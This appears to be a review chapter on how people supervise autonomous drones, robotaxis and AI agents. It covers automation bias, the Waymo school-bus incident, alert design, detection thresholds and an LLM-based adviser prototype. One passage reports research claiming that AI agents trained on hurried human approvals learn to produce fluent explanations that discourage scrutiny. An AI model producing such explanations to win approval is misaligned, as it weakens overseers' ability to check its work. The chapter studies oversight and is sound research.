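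An operator may therefore still feel the strain just after two drones have gone home, and may miss things just after eight have arrived. Hunt and colleagues sensibly suggest adding drones gradually. They also suggest using large changes to "shock" operators out of the leftover workload, but large increases seem unwise during a rescue because they reduced accuracy. They acknowledge that software would normally report a missing drone, and that real operators spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

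*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared drones with road vehicles. Eighteen participants each completed 18 short trials in which they monitored one autonomous vehicle through four camera feeds. Up to three others approached from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second and arrived in just over three seconds. The road vehicle had eight possible threats around it, all at ground level, while the drone had 14 at three altitudes.

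Participants reported lower awareness and higher workload when they monitored the drone. The situation demanded more of them and they understood less of it, but they did not report having less attention to give. The drone scenario had both more threats and a vertical dimension, so the experiment cannot show which of the two made it harder.

Some participants wore a vest that vibrated on the side the threat was coming from. It raised their reported awareness without adding to their workload, even with the screens switched off. This is encouraging, but the awareness questionnaire may have measured confidence. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which its scores were more closely associated with people's confidence than with what they knew. Operators who feel well informed with all three screens off may therefore not be fit to supervise a drone.

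Real operators also have to combine several views. *FleetScape* (2026) describes them switching between separate camera feeds, status panels and flat maps, and mentally rotating each view to match the direction the drone is facing. When a drone flies towards the operator, its left is the operator's right, which is easy to work out for one drone but becomes tiring with eight.

### Trusting the machine when it is wrong

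Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which the operator follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Errors of omission can cancel out the benefit of having a supervisor. Suppose a drone's vision model detects 90 percent of the people it passes, and an operator who watches the video closely would spot half of those it misses. Together they would find 95 percent. An operator who looks only at the images the drone has flagged cannot raise the total above 90 percent, and lowers it whenever they wrongly reject a real sighting.

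Two shootdowns in the 2003 invasion of Iraq are the standard military example of errors of commission. On 23 March, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

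The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had the authority to hold fire and about a minute to use it, but they lacked information. The British board of inquiry found that the battery was operating without its full communications equipment, so the crew could not get a wider picture of the airspace from other units. The electronic check that identifies friendly aircraft also failed, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat rather than spotting false alarms. A US Defense Science Board task force later reported that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

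The screen showed a missile coming towards the crew's own radar, and they had almost no evidence to the contrary. If the classification had been right, holding fire could have killed them. A more alert crew with the same equipment might well have fired too, so complacency alone does not explain the decision. To make the veto useful, the Army would have had to give the crew evidence that did not depend on the Patriot's own classification, such as a working link to the people who knew where the Tornado was.

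### The school bus in Austin

A robotaxi incident in Austin, Texas, involved a different kind of error, although it is often taken for the same kind. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

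Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

The car had recommended nothing, so as far as anyone can tell, this was not automation bias. If anything, the car was behaving cautiously, and the human's answer ended that behavior.

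The wording of the question probably made the agent's task harder. It asked about two things at once, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. It also did not indicate how the answer would affect the car. Texas law requires drivers who approach a stopped school bus with its signals on to stop and stay stopped, so "Yes" would have meant that the car had to wait. The "No" in effect gave it permission to go, but the agent may have seen the question as a routine request to label a picture.

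There is a case for asking agents only to report what they see, because they help cars in several states and the software can then apply each state's traffic law. But an agent who does not know what depends on an answer has no reason to take longer over this question than over one about a dirty seat. The wording "May I drive past this vehicle while children could be crossing?" would have made clear what depended on the answer, and it would have taken no longer to read.

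A wrong "No" was also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes". It sent a car past children who were boarding, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting until the bus left. Designers could account for this by keeping the car stopped if either its software or the agent detects active signals. Some cars would then wait unnecessarily behind parked buses, which can cause problems too, as the San Francisco blackout showed, but a single mistaken answer could no longer release the car.

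The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Its preliminary account does not explain what prompted the car's question, what the agent could see, how long the agent looked, why the answer was "No", or whether the car would have moved off without an answer. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, Reuters, 2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. The investigation began in January 2026 and could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, warns against guessing at the root cause before the investigation ends.

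In any case, the agent's answer cannot explain the whole series of incidents. The school district had documented 19 by late November 2025, according to an email from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to Waymo (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described a software fault that made cars stop for a school bus and then set off again before the bus's signals ended. Waymo had already updated the software by the time of that report. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after it.

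Waymo told CBS News that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year in the Austin district. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. To settle this, someone would have to publish how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered.

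### Skills that fade

An operator who has noticed and understood a failure still has to know what to do about it. Bainbridge describes how experienced plant operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshoot and correct repeatedly. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether an odd reading is due to a fault in the plant or their own clumsy last action. And they take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

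She also worried that the next generation of supervisors would lack the experience of running the plant by hand that the first generation could draw on. In search and rescue, some of today's drone operators may have flown search patterns manually, but recruits who start with drones that fly themselves will not have done so unless someone makes them practise.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to coding agents and other AI agents, and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent get less practice at the analysis needed to check it. The agent's plans, tool calls and explanations also arrive faster than they can read them, and they fall back on shortcuts. For example, some experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it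 passes its tests.

The paper also describes a problem that did not arise in the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. A tired overseer approves quickly, especially when the explanation is fluent and easy to skim. If those approvals count as successes in training, the next version will produce more explanations of that kind, and the next overseer will be even less likely to look closely.

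There is good evidence that people over-rely on AI output while they are using it, but weaker evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of ability. For the second claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on workers' own reports and on early measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from supervising an agent. A better test would follow overseers for a year, have some of them do part of the work unaided each week, and compare how many planted errors each group caught at the end.

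They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses. The second point is persuasive, because an operator who has learned which shapes a drone's vision model mistakes for people may have to start again after the next update.

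### What helps supervisors catch errors

People catch machines' errors more often under some conditions than others. The Uber operator in Tempe, for instance, had responded promptly to a warning earlier in the trip. Keeping part of the task also seems to help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets for pilots, who responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release the weapon than when the computer did everything.

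But more involvement is not always better. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and then had the extra work of checking the computer. If an operator is going to examine every image anyway, having to respond to each of the drone's guesses only adds to the workload.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. A drone could show the operator the doubtful image in the snow without its score of 0.43, then reveal the score once the operator has recorded whether there is a person in it. This takes a few extra seconds but prevents the score from influencing the operator's judgment. It does not prevent plain misperception. The agent in the school-bus case got it wrong even though there was apparently no machine recommendation.

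Another suggestion is to plant known errors and see whether the operator catches them. A river team could insert an old image of a swimmer that the vision model had missed. This would measure attention directly, and missing several in a row would be a good reason to send the operator for a break. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The team could probably avoid losing their trust by telling them that some errors are tests and identifying each one immediately afterwards. It should also stop the tests as soon as a real sighting comes in.

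Breaks and rotations can relieve fatigue, but each incoming operator needs time to build up a picture of the situation. If attention fades after half an hour and a newcomer needs 15 minutes to catch up, a team that swaps operators every 30 minutes will have two people at the screen half the time. Each post then needs an average of one and a half operators instead of one. That is affordable for a single search, but a company that runs thousands of cars has a strong incentive to skip the overlap.

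Training helps most when it includes doing the job. Bainbridge recommends that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is too risky. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she would teach general strategies for solving problems rather than fixed responses. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice on the job. A river team could switch off the vision model during a drill and have the operator finish the search by eye, which would also test whether anyone on the team can still search without the model.

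## How the mission state reaches the operator

Software has to label part of a drone's camera image, judge how far to trust the label, rank the result against other news and put it into words on the operator's screen. Useful information can get lost at every step. We will follow the possible victim in the snow, which has a confidence score of 0.43, through these steps, and we will assume that the drone that spotted it is the one marked blue on the operator's screen.

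### How the drone decides whether to ask

The blue drone's vision model draws a box round a shape in the water and labels it "person". Abraham and colleagues define the confidence score as the probability that such a label is correct, given the evidence the model uses. A model trained on few images of snow may use the wrong evidence, and can then give a wrong label a high score. Their design therefore adds two checks on the model's reliability.

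The first check estimates how uncertain the model is. The software runs the image through the model several times, switching off a different random part of the network each time. The model is fairly stable if the scores stay close to 0.43, but the original score is unreliable if they jump between 0.1 and 0.8. The estimate also allows for camera noise, such as glare and vibration. The software ignores brief fluctuations so that the drone doesn't send a request for help in one frame and withdraw it in the next.

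The second check compares the scene with the vision model's training images. One classifier tags the weather and light, and another model picks out the water and the people. The software then estimates how often the vision model would find a real person in such conditions, at a given rate of false alarms. If the scene is snowy but hardly any training images show snow, the two don't match, which statisticians call covariate shift.

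If either check fails, the software treats the vision model as unreliable. The drone then follows these rules:

| Confidence score | Vision model reliable | Vision model unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the detection threshold | Starts tracking and notifies the operator | Sends a high-priority alert and asks permission to track |
| Between the alert and detection thresholds | Sends a low-priority alert and carries on | The same |

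In the paper's example, the detection threshold is 0.4, so a drone with a score of 0.43 would normally start tracking by itself. Because of the snow, it first requests the operator's approval. For that one decision, the operator moves from on the loop to in the loop.

The reliability checks only change what happens above the detection threshold. But a model that performs poorly in snow may give a real victim a score of 0.1, which is too low to trigger any alert. The rules are therefore better at preventing false alarms, such as a log mistaken for a person, than at preventing missed victims. Designers could lower the threshold in unfamiliar conditions, or mark the affected stretch of river as not properly searched so that someone goes back to it.

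### From the ground station to the screen

The blue drone's message travels by radio to the ground station, where software combines it with data from the other drones and from the operator. In their 2022 extension of MAPE-K, Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe runtime models that turn this combined data into information the operator can see and use.

The ground station shows every drone's current task in one shared diagram. Each drone carries a state machine, a list of the tasks it can do and the events that move it from one task to another. The ground station merges these lists and marks each drone's current task with a coloured token. In the paper's example, the green delivery drone is on standby, red and orange are searching, purple is on surveillance, and blue has detected a victim. Without the diagram, an operator would have to piece this together from five separate panels. The diagram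 shows that the red drone is searching but not whether its lens has iced up.

A second model, which builds on the description of human-drone interactions that Agrawal and colleagues published in 2020, determines which alerts are displayed. People who know the mission mark some alerts as essential and rank the rest from 1 to 5. Essential alerts always appear, but a ranked alert appears only if the number on screen stays within a set maximum. For example, if the maximum is four, three alerts are showing, and a doubtful sighting and a routine weather notice arrive together, only the sighting appears because it ranks higher. Both the operator and the software can change the rankings during the mission, and each view, such as the map, has its own list.

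The limit does not apply to essential alerts, so if five drones raise them in the same minute, the operator gets all five. The scheme therefore works only if designers are strict about what counts as essential. That will be hard, since the people responsible for batteries and for airspace will each have a good case for their own alerts. The operator should also see how many alerts the software is holding back.

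The software might also adjust to the operator. Cleland-Huang and colleagues suggest changing the type and frequency of alerts when the operator's responses slow, and list eye trackers among the possible sources of data. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) describes decision support that uses an eye tracker in a simulated convoy mission. One commander oversees three drones, whose operators the computer simulates, on three 70-inch displays and a 55-inch tabletop screen. With four screens to watch, a commander could overlook a warning, so it would help to know which ones he or she has not looked at. Slow responses are harder to interpret, because an operator may be overloaded or may be taking proper care over one difficult image. Sending fewer alerts suits the careful operator only if the withheld alerts can wait.

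A third model writes the explanations. When a drone changes its behaviour, it sends the ground station the event, the action and the reason. The software inserts them into one of four sentence templates, depending on whether the event happened outside or inside the drone and whether the drone or a person started the change. The result might read: "The blue drone identified snow. It is flying 8 metres lower to improve visibility."

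These sentences are easy to produce and quick to read. They describe the rule the drone followed, which helps when the operator wants to know why it is descending. But if the weather classifier has mistaken glare for snow, the sentence will read the same as if the snow were real. A sentence can include high confidence in a sighting as the reason for an action, but the templates have no separate field for a confidence score or another possible cause, so the operator needs the picture next to the words.

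The last of these models tracks what the operator can usefully do at each moment and switches the buttons on and off to match. An operator can ask for video from a drone that is searching, but not from one that is flying home with its cameras off to save power. For the blue drone's sighting, the screen would offer "confirm" and "reject". This reduces the risk that an operator, who is slower than the machines, spends ten seconds on a decision and then sends an order that no longer applies.

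Nelson and colleagues put a similar check on the drone itself. The drone blocks a requested movement if its information about nearby drones is too old. It also turns to face the operator before accepting commands and interprets "right" as the operator's right, so the operator doesn't have to work out which way the drone is pointing.

An interface that hides controls may remove a button the operator needs if the software is wrong about the drone's state. If a button disappears without explanation, the operator has to guess why. Designers should show why a control is unavailable and should never hide the emergency stop. Drone Response keeps handheld radio controllers for emergencies, so a pilot can bypass the screen.

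### When nobody answers

The request for help follows a short algorithm:

1. The drone detects an object but judges its vision model unreliable. It raises an alert and asks the operator for help.
2. An operator who is available watches the video and selects "confirm" or "reject".
3. The server sends the drone the answer.
4. If the waiting period ends without an answer, the server tells the drone so and logs a human failure to respond. Responsibility reverts to the drone.

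The time limit improves on designs without one. In Cheng and Cheng's system for software agents, for instance, an agent can keep checking until somebody makes a decision.

The last step, returning the decision to the drone when the operator doesn't respond, is reasonable only if the drone has a fairly safe action available. The drone requested help because it had rated its own vision as unreliable, and its vision is no more reliable without a response.

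After a sighting, the drone could track the object for two minutes, save the images and position, and go back to searching with the request still open. The team would lose two minutes of one drone's time if the object is a log, but the operator would have a location to return to if it is a person. This would be better than tracking the object until the battery runs low or ignoring it.

Dropping the flotation device on an unconfirmed sighting is riskier, because a float dropped beside a log is no longer available for the victim. Landing where the camera may have missed bystanders is also riskier. For acts like these, the drone should hold its position or fly home if the operator does not respond, unless the designers have decided in advance that waiting would be more dangerous and the drone has other evidence to rely on. A float drop might qualify for this exception if a rescuer on the bank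 has already reported a person at that spot.

Abraham and colleagues expect that several drones will sometimes raise alerts at once, and that those the operator cannot get to will select the best available action on their own in the meantime. An alert can therefore go unanswered even when the system is working as designed. The log should record how many other alerts were open at the time, because an entry that records only a "failure to respond" would make the operator look negligent.

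### Where to set the threshold

Abraham and colleagues propose tuning the system to an "intervention budget", the amount of help the operator can give. They left testing thresholds to later work, so the following numbers are invented.

Suppose several drones search a flooded town for an hour. Twenty people are stranded there, and the vision model also picks out 150 objects that are not people. The drones ask the operator about every detection that scores at or above a chosen threshold. The operator takes 30 seconds per request and always judges correctly.

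| Lowest score that triggers a request | Requests | People missed | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16 | 6 | 8 minutes |
| 0.5 | 26 | 4 | 13 minutes |
| 0.4 | 48 | 2 | 24 minutes |
| 0.3 | 89 | 1 | 44.5 minutes |
| 0.2 | 170 | 0 | 85 minutes |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 adds five requests for each extra person found. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 adds 41 requests for one more person, and going from 0.3 to 0.2 adds 81. Twenty minutes of work to save a life is obviously worthwhile if the operator has nothing else to do, but operators usually have other work.

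The last row is also impossible, because the operator can answer only 120 requests in an hour. Fifty would go unanswered. If the operator took requests at random and the drones dropped the rest, the team would miss about six people, as many as with the highest threshold. If the operator always took the highest-scoring requests first, the unanswered ones would contain less than one person on average. A good ranking can therefore matter as much as the threshold.

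Suppose it snows, and every real person's score falls by 0.1 while the other objects keep theirs. A threshold of 0.4 would miss four people instead of two. To miss only two, the drones would have to lower the threshold to 0.3 and send 88 requests instead of 48. Checking the scene against the training data is useful in practice because a threshold that engineers tuned in summer would perform worse in winter, possibly without anyone noticing.

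### How much of this anyone has tested

Cleland-Huang and colleagues call their 2022 paper "a vision". They had built prototypes of the runtime models but integrated only some of them into the full system.

| Design | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Shared task view, alert ranking, changing controls | Prototypes, shown through examples |
| Request for help | Algorithm and worked example, with untested thresholds |
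| Checked movement commands | Laboratory prototype with a simulated drone |
| Explanations on the drone screen | Measured with people watching recorded missions |
| Language-model planner for a swarm | Measured with drone operators in a simulator |

Engineers can look for hazards before they run a trial with operators. In *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems*, Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues (2021) observe that shifting responsibility to the machine creates new kinds of error in how people and machines interact. They drew up hazard trees, which branch from a danger into the ways it could arise. They checked the trees against recent drone incidents and had six domain experts apply them to planned uses. The trees covered a wide variety of situations and helped the experts think of hazards. This is evidence that the trees are a useful checklist, but it cannot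 show that systems built with them have fewer accidents.

*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how each control action could become unsafe. In its examples, an operator approves or denies the automation's plans. On the river, even with every part working, an operator might approve a plan that was safe a minute earlier but no longer is, or reject a good one because the screen shows an old position for the boat.

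Engineers can use records from real missions to correct their assumptions about what goes wrong. In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres documented 51 human errors in 34 drone missions after Hurricane Ian in 2022. None directly caused an aircraft to fail. They point out that earlier work has concentrated on aviation safety rather than mission success, which includes delivering the data. A hazard analysis limited to crashes would miss a search in which the aircraft lands safely but the pictures are lost.

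### Giving the drone unexpected orders

In spring 2023, one of the Notre Dame group's drones crossed its geofence, a virtual boundary, and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The pilot had not set what the drone should do at the boundary and had left the throttle slightly too high, then lost track of the drone's path and intervened late. In *HIFuzz*, Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024) call it short-sighted to blame the operator for such accidents, and set out to find the parts of a design that turn ordinary mistakes into dangerous ones.

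They adapted fuzz testing, in which software feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs to find failures. The inputs were human actions, such as moving the throttle, changing the flight mode or stopping the motors, at different moments and in different winds. They derived about 160,524 possible combinations from two past incidents, not counting variations in exact timing. They ran 700 in simulation with software acting as the pilot, sorted the results into nine groups, and picked 29 tests for a person to repeat with a real controller and a simulated drone.

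Four reviewers judged 19 of the 29 outcomes problematic. The tests show what can go wrong but not how often pilots get into trouble, because the team chose many of the tests for their abnormal results and the people at the controls were researchers following prompts. In three tests the pilot pressed the switch that should stop the motors. In one, the drone landed immediately, as intended; in another, it flew home; in the third, it struggled with the pilot for control and crashed. The team had not foreseen that conflict, which resembles the one in the two Boeing crashes.

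Another test found that the pilot could select a mode in which the drone stopped responding to the handheld controller. Physical controls let the pilot work around a faulty screen, but they can also cause problems, because the pilot can still flip a physical switch in situations where software would disable an on-screen button.

The throttle problem came from the design. The flight controller would not start unless the throttle was fully down, but a pilot who took over in the air needed it in the middle. The team had been asking pilots to move it during take-off, while watching several drones. Chambers and colleagues rewrote the take-off routine so that the throttle could stay in the middle from the start, and designed an alert for when it is out of place.

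They had run only one of these tests in the field, to confirm a fix. More field tests would be worthwhile, because simulators miss some faults. The group once spent months on a fault that appeared in about one in seven real take-offs but never in simulation.

### What people understood from the explanations

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested explanations on people in 2021. In a first exercise, 26 students watched recorded missions, and 83 percent could not understand or check all the simultaneous events. In response, the designers put a short label stating the event and action beside each drone on the map, and showed a detailed box with images only when the drone's confidence was low.

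They then showed 90-second recordings to 78 crowd workers without drone experience and to seven experts. Each crowd worker saw one recording, and each expert saw all five. The recording stopped after a drone had explained its actions, and the viewers answered questions. In two of the recordings, one drone correctly reported a person while another reported mist that was not there. In these cases, 64 percent of the crowd workers understood both drones' actions with short labels, compared with 48 percent with detailed boxes.

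That supports short explanations only weakly, because each recording had about 16 viewers on average and the difference comes to two or three people. The short labels also did not make the task feel easier: the median score on a standard workload questionnaire was 86 with short labels and 84.5 with detailed ones.

Viewers seldom noticed when a drone was wrong. Crowd workers answered 62.5 percent of questions about the situation correctly when a single drone had judged it correctly, but only 23 percent when a single drone had mistaken an object for a person. Five of the seven experts accepted that false sighting. The paper concludes that explanations made automation bias worse. This may be right, but the study had no comparison group without explanations.

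The results also expose a weakness in showing details only when confidence is low. In one recording the drone was highly confident about the imaginary mist, so the screen left out detail that might have helped a viewer question it. Viewers could also check the video for errors. More than 80 percent of crowd workers looked at it, or wanted to, when one drone reported an event, but only about 20 percent reported viewing both streams when two drones reported events. A small picture beside each short label might provide most of the benefit of both designs.

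Viewers did better when the display specified what a drone needed. In another recording, a mechanical failure made a controller icon blink beside the words "Needs Manual control". Six of the seven experts noticed the failure and said they would have taken over, though none of them actually had to land the drone.

### A language model between the operator and the swarm

In all these designs the machine reports to the operator, but a language model can also turn the operator's wishes into a plan. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that turns spoken instructions and marks on a map into a program for three drones. One maps the area, one looks for survivors with an infrared camera, and one relays communications. The operator sees a plain summary, can inspect the model's reasoning and the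 code, and approves the plan or asks for changes.

Ten operators, from novices to experts, tried each of four methods in ten simulated disasters, for a total of 400 trials. A trial failed if a drone hit an obstacle, lost its link or entered a zone of dangerous wind.

| Method | Missions that succeeded | Average time | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the program by hand | 87% | 1,295 s | 71.2 |
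| Language model without special guidance | 11% | 393 s | 68.5 |
| Full system, without operator approval | 62% | 387 s | 42.8 |
| Full system, with operator approval | 94% | 463 s | 28.3 |

The comparison with the first row makes the new system look better than it should, because few rescue teams direct drones by writing and debugging Python. A good map interface of the kind the Notre Dame group uses would be a fairer baseline. The paper also reports that workload fell by 42.9 percent compared with programming by hand, but the drop was 42.9 points, or about 60 percent.

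In the last two rows, operator approval raised the success rate by 32 percentage points and added 76 seconds. Half of the 38 failures without approval came from wind zones that appeared during the mission. Operators could respond to a weather alert by telling the model to avoid part of the map. Some of the gain may have come from the alert rather than human judgment, and a planner that received the same alert directly might also have avoided the wind. Testing a fifth method, with the alert but no approval, would have separated the two effects.

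It is unclear how approval affected the operators' workload. In the results table, workload was lower when they had to check the plans, but in the text it rises from 28.3 to 42.8 with feedback. One of the two must be a mistake. The paper also claims that confirmation removes the risk of errors introduced by the language model, but six percent of the missions with approval still failed.

Ji and colleagues call their arrangement "human-on-the-loop", but no plan starts until the operator confirms it, so the operator is in the loop for plan approval. Their trials do not cover the case where a busy operator leaves the plan unread. In a search for survivors, the resulting delay could matter more than the 76 seconds.

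## Advisers for safety, ethics and regulation

The displays described so far show the operator what the drones are doing, but much less about what the operator may or ought to do. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang wrote in May 2025 that existing tools raise alerts about matters such as flying too close to the terrain, but that little work had addressed operators' need to understand the wider safety, ethical and regulatory concerns behind their decisions.

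Fog on the river, for example, may make the flight illegal, because eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), the US federal rules for small civil drones, requires visibility of at least three miles from the control station. The message "flying lower to improve visibility" includes no reminder of this. Some rescue services fly under separate permissions, so the operator also has to know which rules apply.

Hernandez and Cleland-Huang's prototype, RAVEN, uses a language model to produce this kind of reminder. The model plays three advisers, which the paper calls advocates, and RAVEN delivers their advice when conditions change.

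### The three advisers

Software designers often write personas, short profiles of imaginary users with their goals and frustrations, to keep real users in mind. RAVEN uses the same format to describe advisers rather than users. Engineers write each profile before the mission, using published standards to set out the adviser's goals, priorities and area of expertise. During the mission, RAVEN combines the profile with current data.

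| Adviser | Concerns | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Controller | Physical risks, such as collisions and flat batteries | MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for assessing hazards; DO-178C, on aviation software; NASA's handbook on designing systems for people |
| Ethical Governor | Privacy and humanitarian duties | Article 5 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law; IEEE P7001, on transparency in autonomous systems; Red Cross codes of conduct |
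| Regulatory Auditor | Flight rules and permissions | Part 107; DO-200B, on aeronautical data |

Hernandez and Cleland-Huang mention other advisers that engineers could add, including a mission effectiveness analyst. This analyst seems important for a rescue, because without it only the Ethical Governor's humanitarian codes favour continuing to look for the missing person, while the other two advisers mostly give reasons to slow down or stop.

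Some of these standards are of little use to an operator with a drone in the air. DO-178C concerns how developers assure their software, which the operator cannot change during a flight. MIL-STD-882E covers much more than flight. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › System Safety* describes it as an approach to eliminating hazards where possible and minimising the remaining risk, from design to disposal.

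The military standard contains a matrix that an operator could use, which rates each risk by severity and probability. In the version presented by NDIA, a US defence industry association, a critical hazard with a remote probability is a medium risk. If the probability rises to occasional, the risk becomes serious. An adviser could report such a change as the wind strengthens, so that the operator knows how much the risk has increased. None of the advice printed in the RAVEN paper includes a rating.

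### From a rising wind to two sentences

RAVEN keeps a runtime model of the mission state, which the paper calls the world state. The paper follows one change in it through four steps:

1. **An event starts the process.** The wind speed is 22 mph and the forecast is worsening. RAVEN counts this as a significant change.
2. **The model selects advisers.** A fixed prompt summarises the world state and asks which advisers are relevant. The expected answer selects only the Safety Controller, because the wind threatens the drone's stability. It gives reasons for omitting the others: no privacy or humanitarian conflict is evident, and the wind raises no active regulatory issue.
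3. **The selected adviser responds.** RAVEN prompts the model again in the role of Safety Controller, adding references to the standards and the relevant mission data. The expected advice is to fly lower and slower, watch for sudden changes in wind direction, be ready to pause or abort, and confirm that the sensors needed to track turbulence are working.
4. **The model summarises the advice.** The operator gets two sentences. One warns that high gusts require immediate adjustments to "flight parameters", and the other recommends reassessing conditions regularly and being ready to suspend the mission.

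These are condensed examples of what the model should produce, so they presumably show RAVEN at its best. Yet the summary omits the most useful part of the advice. It replaces "fly lower and slower" with an adjustment to flight parameters, so an operator who reads only the summary will not know which parameters to change. The summary also mentions high gusts, although the triggering data contained only a wind speed and a forecast. Gusts are likely in such weather, but the operator might think they had been measured.

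The advice also leaves out the flight home into the wind, which could matter more than the drone's stability.

Another weakness is that the model selects advisers based on the event, before any of them has given advice. When the event is wind, it leaves out the Ethical Governor because wind alone raises no humanitarian issue. Aborting the search for a drowning man does raise one, but the Safety Controller suggests this only after the model has selected the advisers. RAVEN could fix this by repeating the selection after the first round of advice.

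The Regulatory Auditor's absence is also debatable. The operating rules in the eCFR set no wind limit, but they ban careless or reckless flying and require the pilot to ensure that losing control of the drone would not create an undue hazard. A strong, worsening wind could make both requirements relevant.

### What the evaluation tested

Hernandez and Cleland-Huang used 15 scenarios to develop RAVEN. In a baseline scenario with good visibility, valid permissions and no hazards, the advisers correctly produced no guidance. Other scenarios tested safety, ethics or regulation separately, and five combined all three. When the researchers found generic advice, a poor choice of advisers or a failure to anticipate a risk, they revised the prompts and the way RAVEN presented the data.

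They then froze the prompts and asked two drone researchers, who had seen one example, to write new scenarios. The evaluation used three of these: a drone with a low battery over a neighbour's lawn, a drone filming beside a prison during a search for a lost person, and a drone in wind shear near a tall building. Software supplied the data, and the evaluation did not involve flying a drone or showing the advice to an operator.

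RAVEN selected all three advisers for the lawn scenario, the Ethical Governor and Regulatory Auditor for the prison, and the Safety Controller and Regulatory Auditor for the building. Those choices look reasonable. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang judged the advice to be relevant and within each adviser's area, but wrote that they "cannot yet claim that it is useful to human operators". Three scenarios are too few to estimate how often RAVEN goes wrong.

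The evaluation also didn't compare the language model with a simpler method. A checklist in ordinary code, with rules such as "if the authorisation expires within 30 minutes, warn the operator", could have produced much of the advice in these tests. A language model should do better when conditions combine in ways nobody wrote rules for, and testing it against a checklist could show whether it does.

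### Reading the advice

The paper prints the advisers' full, unsummarized responses for the three tests. Those for the lawn test total just over 100 words, even counting each variable name as one word. At 240 words a minute, they would take about 26 seconds to read, and fragments such as `restrictedAreas.distanceMeters=10` would slow most people down.

The drone has five minutes of power left, so the operator has time to consult the advisers, but their advice is not very useful. The Safety Controller recommends finding "a valid landing zone", although the paper's title for the scenario includes "No Safe Landing". The Regulatory Auditor recommends monitoring the battery. This repeats the Safety Controller's concern and contradicts the paper's claim that each adviser kept strictly to its own area.

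The message omits the most useful regulatory fact, which is that Part 107 lets a pilot deviate from any of its rules as far as necessary in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action. The exemption does not cover other laws, so the neighbour could still complain about trespass, but an operator who knew of it could stop hesitating over a flight rule. A better message might be: "You may break a flight rule if this emergency requires it. Check the lawn for people before landing."

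The Regulatory Auditor advised "strict separation from the restricted property", which was a neighbour's lawn. Part 107 requires permission to fly in restricted areas from the agency that uses or controls them, but a neighbour's lawn is not a restricted area in that sense. RAVEN's world state lists private property under `restrictedAreas`, and the model may simply have followed that label. Local law may restrict landing on the lawn, but the advice does not identify any such law.

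In the prison test, the world state records that notification is required. The Regulatory Auditor's advice was to "notify authorities as needed", which leaves open whether notification is required and doesn't identify whom to call. The operator would need the name and number of the prison's control room.

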